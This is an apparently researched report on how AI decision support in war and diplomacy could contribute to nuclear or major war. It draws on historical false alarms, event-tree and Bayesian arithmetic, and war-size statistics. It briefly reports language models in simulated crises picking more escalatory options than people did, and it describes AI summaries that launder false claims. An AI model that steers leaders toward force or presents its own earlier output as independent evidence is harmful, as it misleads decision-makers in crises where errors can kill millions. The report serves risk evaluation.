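# Catastrophic tail risk from AI in war and diplomacy, and how to evaluate systems used there

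## Where AI is used in war and diplomacy, and the terms needed to judge it

Armed forces and foreign ministries use artificial intelligence (AI) mostly to handle information. Software sorts intelligence reports, marks possible targets in satellite images, and translates, summarises and drafts documents. Governments say that people still make the decisions, but those people rely on material that software has selected and worded. In most of this work, a mistake wastes a few hours of someone's time. In a few settings, above all a confrontation between nuclear-armed states, a single mistake could help start a major war, and that mistake might be too rare for ordinary testing to find. Tail risk is the usual term for such dangers, which lie in the far "tail" of the range of possible outcomes.

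### Models, advisers and agents

A language model is a program that continues text. *AI for Diplomats*, a primer from Harvard's Belfer Center, gives roughly this account of how one is trained. Developers first run billions of words through the model until it can predict the next "token", which is a word or a piece of one. They then train it on examples of good answers, and finally adjust it according to which of its answers human raters prefer. A chatbot is a language model that continues a conversation. Most products also choose each token partly by chance, so the same question can get different answers.

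The model receives more than what the user types. The operator adds standing instructions, the earlier conversation and often documents from a database, and may filter the model's inputs or outputs. This matters to evaluators because two offices can license the same model, connect it to different files and filters, and end up with systems that fail in different ways.

A decision-support system is software that analyses information or recommends actions for the people who make the decision. It need not contain a language model. The Belfer Center lists, for example, a State Department model that estimates each country's risk of mass killings of civilians, to help officials allocate resources for prevention. Researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University centre for security and technology, distinguish predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people. Software can calculate where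 a shell will land, but there are no accurate models or direct data for predicting what an enemy will do next, and the CSET researchers conclude that no system can remove that uncertainty.

Advice differs from autonomous action in who takes the last step. A chatbot that drafts a diplomatic cable gives advice, while an AI agent, a system that carries out a task without a person directing each step, might draft the cable and send it. The practical test is whether anything happens in the world before a person approves it. Calling a system an "agent" does not show that it acts autonomously. The War Department, as the US Defense Department is now called, reported hundreds of thousands of agents on the military's AI platform in a May 2026 press release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. At the end of June its AI chief, Cameron Stanley, spoke of more than 100,000 (Edwards 2026, *Cameron Stanley*).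 In September an official with access to the same platform complained in an interview of being unable to build agents there at all (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Many of the agents in those counts are probably chatbots with saved instructions, which only advise.

### In the armed forces

GenAI.mil gives more than 3 million American service members, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial chatbots. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the models are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data, and that officials expect people to use ChatGPT for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. About 1.3 million people had tried the platform within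 five months and 1.7 million by the start of July. By late September, a senior official had claimed more than 2 million users in a single week, according to Defense One's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026). Some managers push staff hard to use it, and one official told Vincent of a standing order that nobody on the team bring in work that has not been through AI at least once.

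The Maven Smart System is much closer to the use of force. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to label objects in drone footage, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, has since turned it into a command-and-control platform that draws on more than 150 sources, including satellites, radar and intercepted signals. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026) describes the display. Image-recognition software draws yellow boxes around possible targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones. Another program proposes a weapon for each target.

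Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). Most of that growth came with the war against Iran, in which officials say Maven helped the US military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the military struck the first 2,000 targets in 96 hours and that Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day. Every Marine Corps command, including the reserves, has had access to Maven since October.

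Palantir maintains that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people select and approve the targets, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). The system's speed makes that assurance somewhat harder to accept. In March the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which then oversaw Maven, said it could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. Spending just one minute checking each would occupy about 17 people full-time. Yet roughly 20 people in one Army corps now match the targeting output of a 2,000-person cell from the 2003 Iraq war, according to Tom's Hardware. The 1,000 an hour is a capacity, and the strikes on Iran averaged about 340 a day, but nobody has published how long a reviewer spends on each recommendation.

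Language models have also moved onto classified networks. In May 2026 the War Department announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to run their AI on these networks for "lawful operational use". The stated purposes are to combine data faster, give commanders a better picture of the situation and support their decisions. The limits are only partly public. OpenAI had said in March that the military would not use its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for high-stakes automated decisions or to direct autonomous weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026). Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026) cites a person familiar with one company's contract, who said it calls for human oversight of missions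 where AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously. None of these terms would exclude a model that drafts options for a human to choose from, because a person would formally still make the decision.

The model inside such a system can also change within months. Maven used Anthropic's Claude until the company insisted on contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and began moving its classified work to other models; the dispute is in the courts. By September all of the Maven work had moved. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told Vincent and other reporters that users liked the newer ChatGPT better and found Grok much faster. User preference and speed don't show how often a model makes rare errors, and any evidence about Claude's rare errors mostly stopped applying when it was replaced.

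### In diplomacy and intelligence

Much of diplomats' work is reading and writing. State Department staff produced an average of 6,300 cables a day in 2023, and the department's chatbot, StateChat, is meant largely to speed up that work. The Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund that put $18.2 million into the project, reports in *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work* that StateChat has reached 62,000 employees and 98 per cent of posts abroad. Users report saving an average of two hours a week.

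IBTimes UK's *US State Department Outlines AI Expansion Strategy in New Enterprise Playbook* (2026) reports that, in the department's own survey, a leading complaint among users who saved no time was that verifying the output took longer than doing the task by hand. This matters because verification catches errors, and if careful verification can cancel out the time saved, busy people have a reason to do less of it.

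The State Department's next step is AI agents that work unprompted while a diplomat drafts a cable, with one flagging relevant guidance and another checking related cables. Amy Ritualo, its acting chief data and AI officer, has ruled out letting agents make foreign policy decisions, though staff might use them to stress-test a policy, according to FedScoop's *State Department eyes agentic AI for taking on ‘high-volume workflows’* (2026). *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reports that staff have been under orders since October to write "super intelligence" instead of "AI", so the department's newer documents use a different term for the same software.

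Negotiators use AI mainly to prepare. Kruchoski's *Leading from the Edge* describes a six-hour contest at which teams of American diplomats built tools including chatbots for practising negotiation. WBHM's *Is AI the future of America’s foreign policy?* reports that researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, trained a model to look for ceasefire terms that Russia and Ukraine might accept, using news reports of what each side wanted and hundreds of peace treaties. Small delegations have the most to gain. In the World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations* (2025), a Gambian official who tried an AI aid for climate talks said that using it while negotiating alone was like having a colleague in the room.

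Intelligence work overlaps with these uses, since much of what Maven processes is intelligence reporting. The Associated Press reported in 2024 that thousands of analysts across the 18 American intelligence agencies were also using Osiris, a CIA chatbot, to summarise unclassified material.

Other governments disclose less, and the uses they disclose vary in ambition. France's 13,000 diplomatic staff have had a translation and transcription tool, DiploIA, since May 2025, though Slator's *French Government Quietly Deploys a Language AI Tool for 13K Diplomats* notes that little official information exists about it. The German foreign ministry's digital strategy to 2029, *Bessere Außenpolitik durch digitale Unterstützung*, promises data-based recommendations for action. The ministry already has its own data and AI platform, PLAIN, and can draw on reports from some 230 missions. A wrong recommendation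 about what to do can be a more serious error than a garbled translation. NATO acquired a version of Maven in March 2025.

The public record on China is thin. The Chinese government wrote in its 2019 defence white paper that intelligent warfare was on the horizon. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers with ties to the People's Liberation Army had adapted Llama, an open model from the American company Meta, into a tool for intelligence work and operational decisions. This shows interest and some skill, but not that a system is in service. Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, writes that the major military powers all now use decision-support systems and guard the details closely, and that this secrecy leads each to assume the worst about the others. If so, an evaluator in one country has to consider that an adversary's software, which the evaluator cannot test, may be misreading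 the same crisis.

### The crisis adviser

Suppose a government builds a "crisis adviser" for its national crisis staff, the small group that briefs leaders when a confrontation breaks out. The system is hypothetical, but each of its functions already exists in some real system. It is a language model on a classified network that summarises incoming reports and drafts response options, such as a protest note, a naval movement or a call to the other side's leader. The staff consult it 1,000 times a year, mostly when there is no crisis. Staff officers review every draft, and correct or discard it, before anything reaches a minister. The adviser cannot send orders or move ships.

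An AI adviser's average-case performance is how well it does on typical inputs, usually reported as one score. If reviewers check 200 of its summaries and find 194 accurate, the score is 97 per cent. Tail risk is the danger from outcomes that are very unlikely but extremely harmful. Suppose that once in 10,000 consultations the adviser merges two reports and describes a missile exercise as preparation for a launch. At 1,000 consultations a year, it would make this error about once a decade, and its score would hardly change.

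In this report, a catastrophe is an irreversible outcome on the scale of nuclear use or a major war. A government causes one if it believes a false summary and fires a nuclear weapon first. An air strike on the wrong house is horrific, but it counts as a catastrophe only if it leads to a major war through escalation, meaning steps that make a conflict more violent or wider.

A barrier is a check, human or technical, that can stop an error before it causes harm. One barrier for the crisis adviser would be a rule that an officer must read the original reports before any option involving force goes forward. The false summary then gets through only if the officer misreads the originals too, or skips this step because there is no time.

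The crisis adviser is not part of nuclear command and control, which consists of the people, sensors, communications and procedures a state uses to watch over its nuclear weapons and order their use. Garcia sees the gravest risk in putting AI there. But the adviser could still do harm if AI were kept out of command and control, because the leader who can order nuclear use may have read the adviser's summary an hour before deciding.

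Counts of users, targets struck and hours saved cannot justify a government's use of such a system, because a system that makes one dangerous error a decade would produce the same counts as one that makes none.

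## Tracing how an AI error could lead to catastrophe

An evaluation begins with a diagram of how a wrong output from the system could lead to a catastrophe, including the events that would have to happen and the barriers that could stop them. Engineers call this an event tree because it branches at every barrier, with one branch where the barrier catches the error and another where the error continues. To calculate the chance of a catastrophe, they multiply the chance of the first error by the chance that each barrier fails, given that everything before it has already gone wrong.

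The crisis adviser's false summary, which describes a missile exercise as preparation for a launch, occurs about once in ten years. The other numbers below are invented, but an evaluator would have to supply numbers for steps like these.

| Step | Barriers as strong as on a quiet day | Barriers weakened by a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser produces the false summary | 0.1 a year | 0.1 a year |
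| This happens during a crisis | 1 in 50 | 1 in 50 |
| The reviewing officer misses it | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 |
| The minister orders a military move because of it | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 |
| The other side's response leads to a major war | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| Chance of catastrophe per year | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 40,000 |

Both columns describe the same software, but the right-hand one assumes that the officer is rushed and the minister already expects an attack. Those changes alone make the result 25 times higher. Someone who times and tests the officer on an ordinary day will get the left-hand figure, even though the error causes harm under the right-hand conditions.

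### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

False warning is the pathway with the longest record. American satellites detect the heat of a missile's motor, and radars then track the missile. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes how duty officers at the main command posts conferred when a signal looked suspicious. If they could not dismiss it, more senior officers joined, and if the threat persisted the president would join too. Duty officers held 78 conferences on possibly threatening detections in 1979 and 69 more in the first half of 1980. Four alarms reached the senior officers in that time, and none reached the president.

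One of the four came on 9 November 1979, when a test scenario simulating a mass Soviet attack appeared on the live display at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missiles. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) is the official account given to President Carter. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the satellites and radars were working normally and showed nothing. Officers at other command posts, which received the sensor data directly, noticed the mismatch within a minute, and senior officers judged the attack false in under six. This second route for the data was the barrier that held, because it bypassed the faulty display.

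Some barriers had already failed. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that ten fighters had taken off, along with the president's emergency command aircraft, which left without him. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, assured Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert, but Kimball (2019) writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert. According to a headline on another National Security Archive posting, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way, which is hard to reconcile with Brown's figure of six minutes. Brown had an interest in defending his department, so an evaluator should treat an operator's account of a near miss with some caution.

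On 3 June 1980 a failed 46-cent chip began putting the digit 2 in place of zeros in NORAD's routine messages to other command posts. The bomber command's screens showed two missiles, then more. Crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. According to Hart and Goldwater, officers concluded within minutes that the data were wrong because the sensors showed no launches, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would follow, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. Officers could again check the warning against the direct feed from the sensors, and this time their idea of what an attack should look like also helped.

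The senators concluded that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war. In 1985 the GAO, the audit office of Congress, told a congressional committee that forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The two judgements are compatible because the later barriers were never tested. But in both 1979 and 1980, officers relied mainly on the direct sensor feed to recognise the false alarm, and they would have had much less evidence if the sensors themselves had been wrong.

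Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, faced this situation on 26 September 1983. A satellite had registered sunlight on cloud tops as a missile launch, and the program meant to filter out such signals failed, according to RFE/RL. Petrov's system reported one American missile and then four more. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* gives his reasons for doubting it: a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, the satellites were unreliable, and the ground radar showed nothing. His orders were to report the alarm to his superiors, as WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, The Man Who Saved the World, Dies at 77* (2017) explains, but he didn't. In a remark preserved by the National Security Archive, Petrov said he believed that if he had passed the alarm on, "nobody would have said a word against it".

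In 1983 the barrier was one officer's judgement, which went against the rules. An event tree based on those rules would have shown the alarm getting past him almost every time. Petrov's doubts also depended on details: the number of missiles, the age of the satellites and the lack of radar confirmation. A language model asked to condense the same reports might produce "satellites report missile launches from the United States", which is accurate but omits all of those details. It is worth testing whether the crisis adviser's summaries keep the number of missiles, the source of the report and the source's known weaknesses.

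### Why most alarms of a rare event are false

Petrov's instinct has a mathematical basis. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an event is really happening once an alarm has sounded, and it depends heavily on how likely the event was beforehand, which statisticians call the prior. Take a warning system that checks for an attack at regular intervals. Let the prior be 1 in 1,000,000 at any one check, the false-alarm rate 1 in 10,000, and detection of a real attack practically certain. Then:

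chance that the alarm is true = 0.000001 ÷ (0.000001 + 0.0001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1 per cent.

If a warning system gives the wrong answer once in 10,000 checks, a million checks that include one real attack will produce about 100 false alarms and one real alarm, so only about one alarm in 101 is real.

If a second sensor with the same error rates also sounds an alarm, and its errors are independent of the first sensor's, the chance of a real attack rises from 1 per cent to 99 per cent. If the supposed second source is an AI summary of the first sensor's report, it adds no evidence and the chance stays at 1 per cent, but the people reading it may not know that.

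The prior matters just as much. Suppose a crisis leads a leader to believe that the chance of attack at a given check is 1 in 1,000. The leader would then calculate that the same single alarm has a 91 per cent chance of being true. This reasoning is sound if the fear is well founded, but if the fear comes from the crisis adviser's false summary, the adviser has made a sensor error believable without affecting the warning system.

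According to the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair, NORAD's old procedures gave equal weight to satellites, radar and strategic intelligence, and positive indications from any two were enough for a high-confidence warning. Language models now summarise the kind of material that makes up strategic intelligence. Under the old procedures, a bad summary and one faulty satellite would have been enough for a high-confidence warning.

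### Estimating the whole chain

Blair's account is reported in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013), in which Barrett, Baum and Hostetler tried to quantify every step for the United States and Russia. They define inadvertent war as one in which one side wrongly believes it is under attack and launches what it thinks is a counterattack. Their diagram is, strictly speaking, a fault tree, which starts from the catastrophe and works back to its causes, but the multiplication is the same.

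Models of war by false alarm multiply the number of serious false alarms per year by the chance that an alarm reaches the leader and the chance that the leader then launches. They add the results for several kinds of false alarm. If the total rate is x per year, the chance of at least one such war in t years is 1 − e^(−xt). If officers need y minutes on average to resolve an alarm and the leader has w minutes to decide, the chance that the alarm is still unresolved at the deadline is e^(−w/y). With ten minutes to decide and an average of five to resolve, that is about 14 per cent.

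The model treats crises separately and assumes, as its most likely value, one US-Russian crisis in 50 years. A crisis lasts between 13 and 30 days, during which an unresolved alarm from a single sensor may be enough to reach the leader. Because many of the inputs are ranges, Barrett and colleagues ran the calculation 10,000 times with values drawn from them. The yearly chance of inadvertent war had a median of 0.9 per cent, a mean of 2 per cent and a 90 per cent range of 0.02 to 7 per cent. About half of the mean risk comes from periods of low tension. Assuming that leaders would never believe an alarm in those periods lowers the mean to 1 per cent.

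The least well-supported estimate is the chance that a leader launches. No leader ever has, and Barrett and colleagues knew of only one who had explicitly considered it, after Russian radar picked up a Norwegian scientific rocket in 1995. For an event that has never happened in n opportunities, they start by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely and then update on the record, which gives an average probability of 1/(n + 2). With only one such case, this puts the chance of launch at one in three, a figure that mostly reflects how little anyone knows about leaders in that position.

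Other problems are that the alarm rates come from American data for 1977 to 1983, and that the model treats Russia's systems as equivalent and assumes that most of its inputs vary independently. The 37 years without such a war are little help as a check, since they can only rule out a yearly chance above about 8 per cent. Barrett and colleagues advise readers to give more weight to ranges and trends than to single values.

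The model is more useful for comparing barriers. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time, and the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent. An evaluator can add an AI system to the tree and ask which numbers it would change. The system might add false alarms, make an alarm more likely to reach the leader, shorten the time for checking, or link two sources that used to be independent. Testing the software alone would reveal only the added alarms.

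### Other ways a war could start or spread

Striking the wrong target leads to catastrophe only if the target matters to a nuclear-armed state, but armed forces use much of the same equipment for nuclear and conventional war. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, cites Russia's Iskander system, which fires missiles with either kind of warhead, and American early-warning satellites, which watch for both kinds of attack. If software labels an Iskander unit as ordinary artillery and a hurried reviewer approves the strike, Russia may conclude that its enemy has started destroying its nuclear forces.

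How Russia would react is uncertain. According to one account quoted by Barrett and colleagues, Russian doctrine allows leaders to consider a first strike in a crisis after an attack on key parts of the early-warning system. Yet Ukraine has hit a Russian early-warning radar and bomber bases with AI-enabled drones, and Russia has not responded with nuclear weapons. The obvious safeguard is a no-strike list that marks dual-use sites, kept by someone outside the targeting team. Mistakes about these sites should also be counted separately, because an ordinary accuracy score gives a missed launcher the same weight as a missed lorry.

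Advice that favours force is harder to catch, because a reviewer checking facts may find nothing false in it. Suppose the crisis adviser offers three options: move two ships, move six ships, or put the air force on alert. A minister who picks the mildest has still made a military move, and the list left out calling the other government. SIPRI warns that the phrasing and layout of a system's output can push leaders towards escalation even when the system recommends nothing, and language models in simulated crises have often chosen more escalatory options than people. One barrier is to have an officer write a set of options before seeing the adviser's. Another is to require every list to include a step that involves no force, with a proper argument for it.

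When two automated systems face each other, each one's response can trigger the other. A drone's software might jam a radar that has locked on to it, and the air-defence software behind that radar might treat the jamming as the start of an attack and fire, even though both systems would be working as designed. Journalists raised a similar worry in 1980, when, according to the National Security Archive, they asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet officers might see an American alert on their own warning systems and start a "chain reaction", and one official replied, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do".

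AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that opposing military AIs will probably meet for the first time in a live confrontation, because no country will reveal its real capabilities beforehand. Testing one side's system alone would therefore miss the most dangerous behaviour. An evaluator can at least run the system against a range of imitation opponents, including copies of itself, and check whether it has to stop and wait for a person before it fires. The wait helps only if it lasts long enough for someone to call the other side, and newer weapons leave less time for that. Leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming strike. Hypersonic gliders could cut that to less than ten because they manoeuvre around sensors and are detected late.

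Finally, an adversary may misjudge what AI has made possible. A nuclear-armed state is relatively safe from a first strike as long as some of its weapons would survive to hit back. If its leaders come to believe that AI can find their submarines and mobile launchers, they may feel pressure in a crisis to fire before they lose them. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, note that this belief is enough even if the AI is not in service. SIPRI expects large and varied arsenals to stay relatively secure in the near term, and sees more danger for states with smaller forces, such as India, Pakistan and North Korea.

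There is a precedent from 1983, when Soviet forces went on heightened alert around the time of a NATO exercise called Able Archer. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) reports that an American review in 1990 concluded Washington "may have inadvertently placed" relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". No test of the software can find this kind of error, because the software may be working perfectly. The barriers are diplomatic, such as hotlines and advance notice of exercises, and whoever approves the system has to ask whether they exist.

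### Errors made in peacetime

In peacetime, more steps separate an error from catastrophe, so there is more time to intervene. But a mistake can go uncorrected for years. In the 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union had far more bombers, and then far more missiles, than the United States. Both gaps were mythical, but AI Frontiers argues that belief in them contributed to the Cuban Missile Crisis.

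Radar can refute a false alarm within minutes, but equally decisive evidence may never emerge against a false estimate of another government's intentions. If the crisis adviser writes in March that a neighbour is preparing for war, and its April summary draws on the March one, by June the claim will seem to have three sources. One safeguard is to require every summary to link to original reports and to bar the system from using its own earlier output as evidence.

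A failed negotiation also does damage by removing barriers that will be needed in a later crisis. After the 1979 alarm the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the incident was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Officials drafted a reply calling the message "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, thought the wording gratuitously insulting, but the hard-liners won, and Moscow answered that the reply was not satisfactory. No AI was involved, but a government might now ask a model to draft such a letter, and a model that favours firm language would have strengthened the hard-liners' case.

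Arms control has a base-rate problem as well. Suppose a government uses AI to search satellite images for treaty violations, and the software wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent sites. Among ten thousand innocent sites, it would raise a hundred false alarms. If inspectors can visit or the two sides can talk privately, they will clear up most of these. If a minister publicly accuses the other side first, the treaty may collapse, ending the inspections that could have disproved the accusations.

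The last peacetime danger is that many governments may depend on the same few models. Several American offices already use the same commercial systems, and NATO has bought a version of Maven. If two allies have independent systems that each misread a certain kind of report once in 10,000 times, both will misread the same report about once in 100 million times. If both systems run on one model and receive the same report, the figure could be close to once in 10,000. Each government would then take the other's agreement as confirmation. Two rivals could also make the same mistake for this reason. This concern rests on arithmetic rather than past cases, but evaluators can test for it directly by giving the same ambiguous reports to different models and counting how often they make the same mistake. An ally's assessment counts as a barrier only if it rests on different software or different people.

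### Does AI raise or lower the risk?

Maas and colleagues examined which uses of military AI could kill at least a million people, and concluded that the greatest danger lies in how AI could affect the use of nuclear weapons. They thought swarms of autonomous weapons were unlikely to reach that scale soon, partly because a 2019 forecast put worldwide purchases of attack drones at only 2,000 over the following decade. That part of the argument now looks weak, since Iran fired thousands of drones and missiles in this year's war, but nuclear weapons remain far more destructive. AI controls launching or targeting in only one of their six nuclear scenarios. The others include hurried leaders, polluted information and cyberattacks on command systems.

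The AI Frontiers article disputes that one scenario, arguing that no leader would hand over the most important decision of their life, that there is no data from nuclear wars to train a system on, and that American law calls for a human in the loop. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests from China's military found none for nuclear decisions. The article instead warns that people may go to war because AI has fuelled an arms race, misled them or left them too little time to decide. The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026) claims that nuclear-armed states are rapidly integrating AI into nuclear operations, but "operations" covers much more than the decision to launch.

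The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, since both expect a misinformed person to make the fatal decision. They differ on whether leaders would listen to an AI at all. According to the AI Frontiers article, a leader weighing a nuclear strike is very unlikely to consult one. Two months later Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, proposed that American commanders do something very similar. In any case, a leader doesn't need to consult the crisis adviser directly, because a staff officer will do so and pass on the result.

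Peters, of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, wants humans to keep the launch decision and use AI to estimate how an enemy would react. In Peters's example, the United States considers destroying a Chinese naval base with conventional weapons. The model gives a 68 per cent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases, 20 per cent of no response, 10 per cent of a nuclear strike on Guam and 2 per cent of one on Hawaii. Peters argues that if AI predicts an enemy's reaction better than people do, it would be irresponsible not to use it.

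Seeing an estimated 12 per cent chance of nuclear war would help a planner who had been thinking only about the naval base. But nobody could check the estimate, because telling 12 per cent apart from 3 per cent would take dozens of comparable crises, and there have been almost none. A confident estimate that is too low could also make a strike look safe. Planners could instead ask the model which reactions they have overlooked, which would keep most of the benefit without relying on the percentages.

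Another argument for AI is that the existing process is also flawed. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* proposes judging AI support by whether it does better than today's arrangements. This is fair, since the alarm of 1979 happened without AI. Under Barrett and colleagues' formula, if software halved the average time needed to resolve an alarm, from five minutes to two and a half, the chance of its still being unresolved after ten minutes would fall from 14 to about 2 per cent. But if the faster system led leaders to decide after five minutes instead of ten, the chance that the alarm was still unresolved when they decided would go back to 14 per cent.

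The safest use of AI is probably as an extra barrier that can slow a decision but cannot speed one up. A separate program could compare each of the crisis adviser's summaries with the original reports and hold back any that the reports do not support. If it failed, the staff would be no worse off than before, as long as the officers kept reading the originals.

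## Why average scores mislead, and how to set a tolerable failure rate

Tracing the pathways shows an evaluator which errors are dangerous. The evaluator then has to decide how often a system may make them, and the usual accuracy score is a bad guide to that. In an invented example, system A makes an ordinary error, such as a wrong date in a summary, in 1 per cent of its uses and a catastrophic error once in 100,000 uses. System B makes an ordinary error in 5 per cent of its uses but a catastrophic error only once in 10 million. In this example, an ordinary error does 1 unit of harm and a catastrophic error does 10 million.

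The expected loss is the average harm per use. To calculate it, multiply the chance of each kind of error by its harm and add the results:

System A: 0.01 × 1 + 0.00001 × 10,000,000 = 100.01

System B: 0.05 × 1 + 0.0000001 × 10,000,000 = 1.05

System A does about 95 times as much harm as System B, but it would score higher on an ordinary test. On 10,000 questions, A would get about 99 per cent right and B about 95 per cent. The chance that A would make no catastrophic errors on the test is (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or about 90 per cent. Even if A made one, it would be counted as one of a hundred or so errors, and nobody reading the score would notice it.

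The figure of 10 million is arbitrary, but B has the lower expected loss whenever a catastrophe is more than about 4,040 times as bad as a wrong date. Choosing between the two therefore doesn't require a precise estimate of how bad a war would be.

### How bad the worst cases get

The example gives every catastrophe the same size, but real ones vary enormously. Wars are the best-documented case. The widely used Correlates of War data list 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median war had 7,900 battle deaths, while World War II had 16.6 million. World War II alone adds about 175,000 deaths, or 22 times the median, to the average across the 95 wars.

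Statisticians call a distribution like this heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme cases account for much of the total. Human height is not heavy-tailed, because the tallest person alive barely changes the average. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) illustrates the difference with a hypothetical US population whose heights vary as the sizes of wars do, with the average unchanged. One person would be as tall as the Empire State Building, and 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall.

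The meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson argued in the mid-20th century that the sizes of wars follow a power law, meaning that the probability of a war with x deaths is proportional to x^(−α). The value of α determines how quickly wars become rarer as they get larger. Richardson put it at about 1.5 for conflicts with more than 1,000 dead, according to *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019). Clauset, using modern methods and nearly 60 more years of wars, got 1.53 from the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths.

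With an exponent α of 1.53, the chance that a war reaches at least size x falls in proportion to x^(−(α−1)), or x^(−0.53), so wars at least ten times as large are only about 3.4 times as rare. Since deaths go up tenfold while frequency falls by a factor of 3.4, each tenfold step in size adds about three times as much to the average as the step before it. The mean is therefore infinite, as it is for any power law with α of 2 or less. The average of any real list of wars is finite, but it jumps each time a new largest war is added.

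No war can kill more people than there are, so the true mean death toll must be finite. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, estimated it from 565 conflicts since AD 1, each with more than 3,000 casualties, scaled to today's population. They used a logarithmic transformation to move the ceiling of 7.2 billion deaths to infinity, fitted a standard heavy-tailed curve, and converted the result back. For conflicts with at least 145,000 casualties on this scale, the recorded average was 17.7 million, but the "shadow mean" was 36.9 million. With other cut-offs, the shadow mean was between 1.85 and 2.9 times the recorded average. Averaging past wars therefore underestimates the expected toll of the next one, because the record is too short to contain the largest wars that could happen.

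These fits have weaknesses. *How bad could a war get*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, covers six papers and a book that fit power laws to battle deaths, with exponents from 1.35 to 1.74. Only two of those works tried other curves, and in both, other curves also fitted the data well. Large wars are few and their death counts uncertain, so the estimated exponent could easily change, and small changes in it greatly affect the odds of a very large war. With Clauset's starting point of 7,061 deaths, a war that passes it has a 1 in 15 chance of reaching the size of World War II if the exponent is 1.35, but only about 1 in 310 if it is 1.74.

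*Pattern Analysis of World Conflicts over the past 600 years* (2018) finds that a lognormal curve, which has a long tail but a finite mean, fits its data best, though it does not exclude a power law. The estimates are least reliable for wars larger than any on record. Parameters fitted by the political scientist Bear Braumoeller imply a 3 in 10,000 chance that any given war kills 8 billion people, assuming that whatever made small wars grow would continue until nobody was left. In a later forum discussion, *Can a war cause human extinction*, a commenter who had made power-law estimates of this kind conceded that they were very likely too high.

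Researchers also disagree about whether the pattern has changed. Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, concluded that the likelihood of a large war has stayed the same for 200 years. Only five wars with at least 26,625 battle deaths began between 1940 and 2003, but 62 per cent of Clauset's constant-risk simulations contained a stretch at least that calm. The calm would have to last about another century to be statistically significant. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, modelled wars of all sizes instead of just the largest, and found that 1950 was the most likely date of a change for the better. Fagan and colleagues, who estimated the dates from the data, found changes around 1910 and 1950.

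The average is still misleading. A few wars account for most of the deaths whether the distribution is lognormal or a power law. And even if large wars did become rarer around 1950, that doesn't show how deadly a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons would be, because there has never been one.

Clauset and colleagues studied yearly battle deaths from 1946 to 2008 and found that large wars became large by escalating. Their model without escalation did not produce wars as large as the real ones. From one year to the next, fighting was about as likely to become ten times deadlier as ten times less deadly. Very large civil wars tended to de-escalate, but the researchers did not find this tendency in wars between states, although only 18 of those in their data lasted more than a year. An evaluator should therefore not grade an error by its first effect. If a false summary leads two patrol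 boats to exchange fire, the incident will be logged as a minor failure, but whether it stays minor depends on events that have little to do with the summary.

### The average of the worst cases

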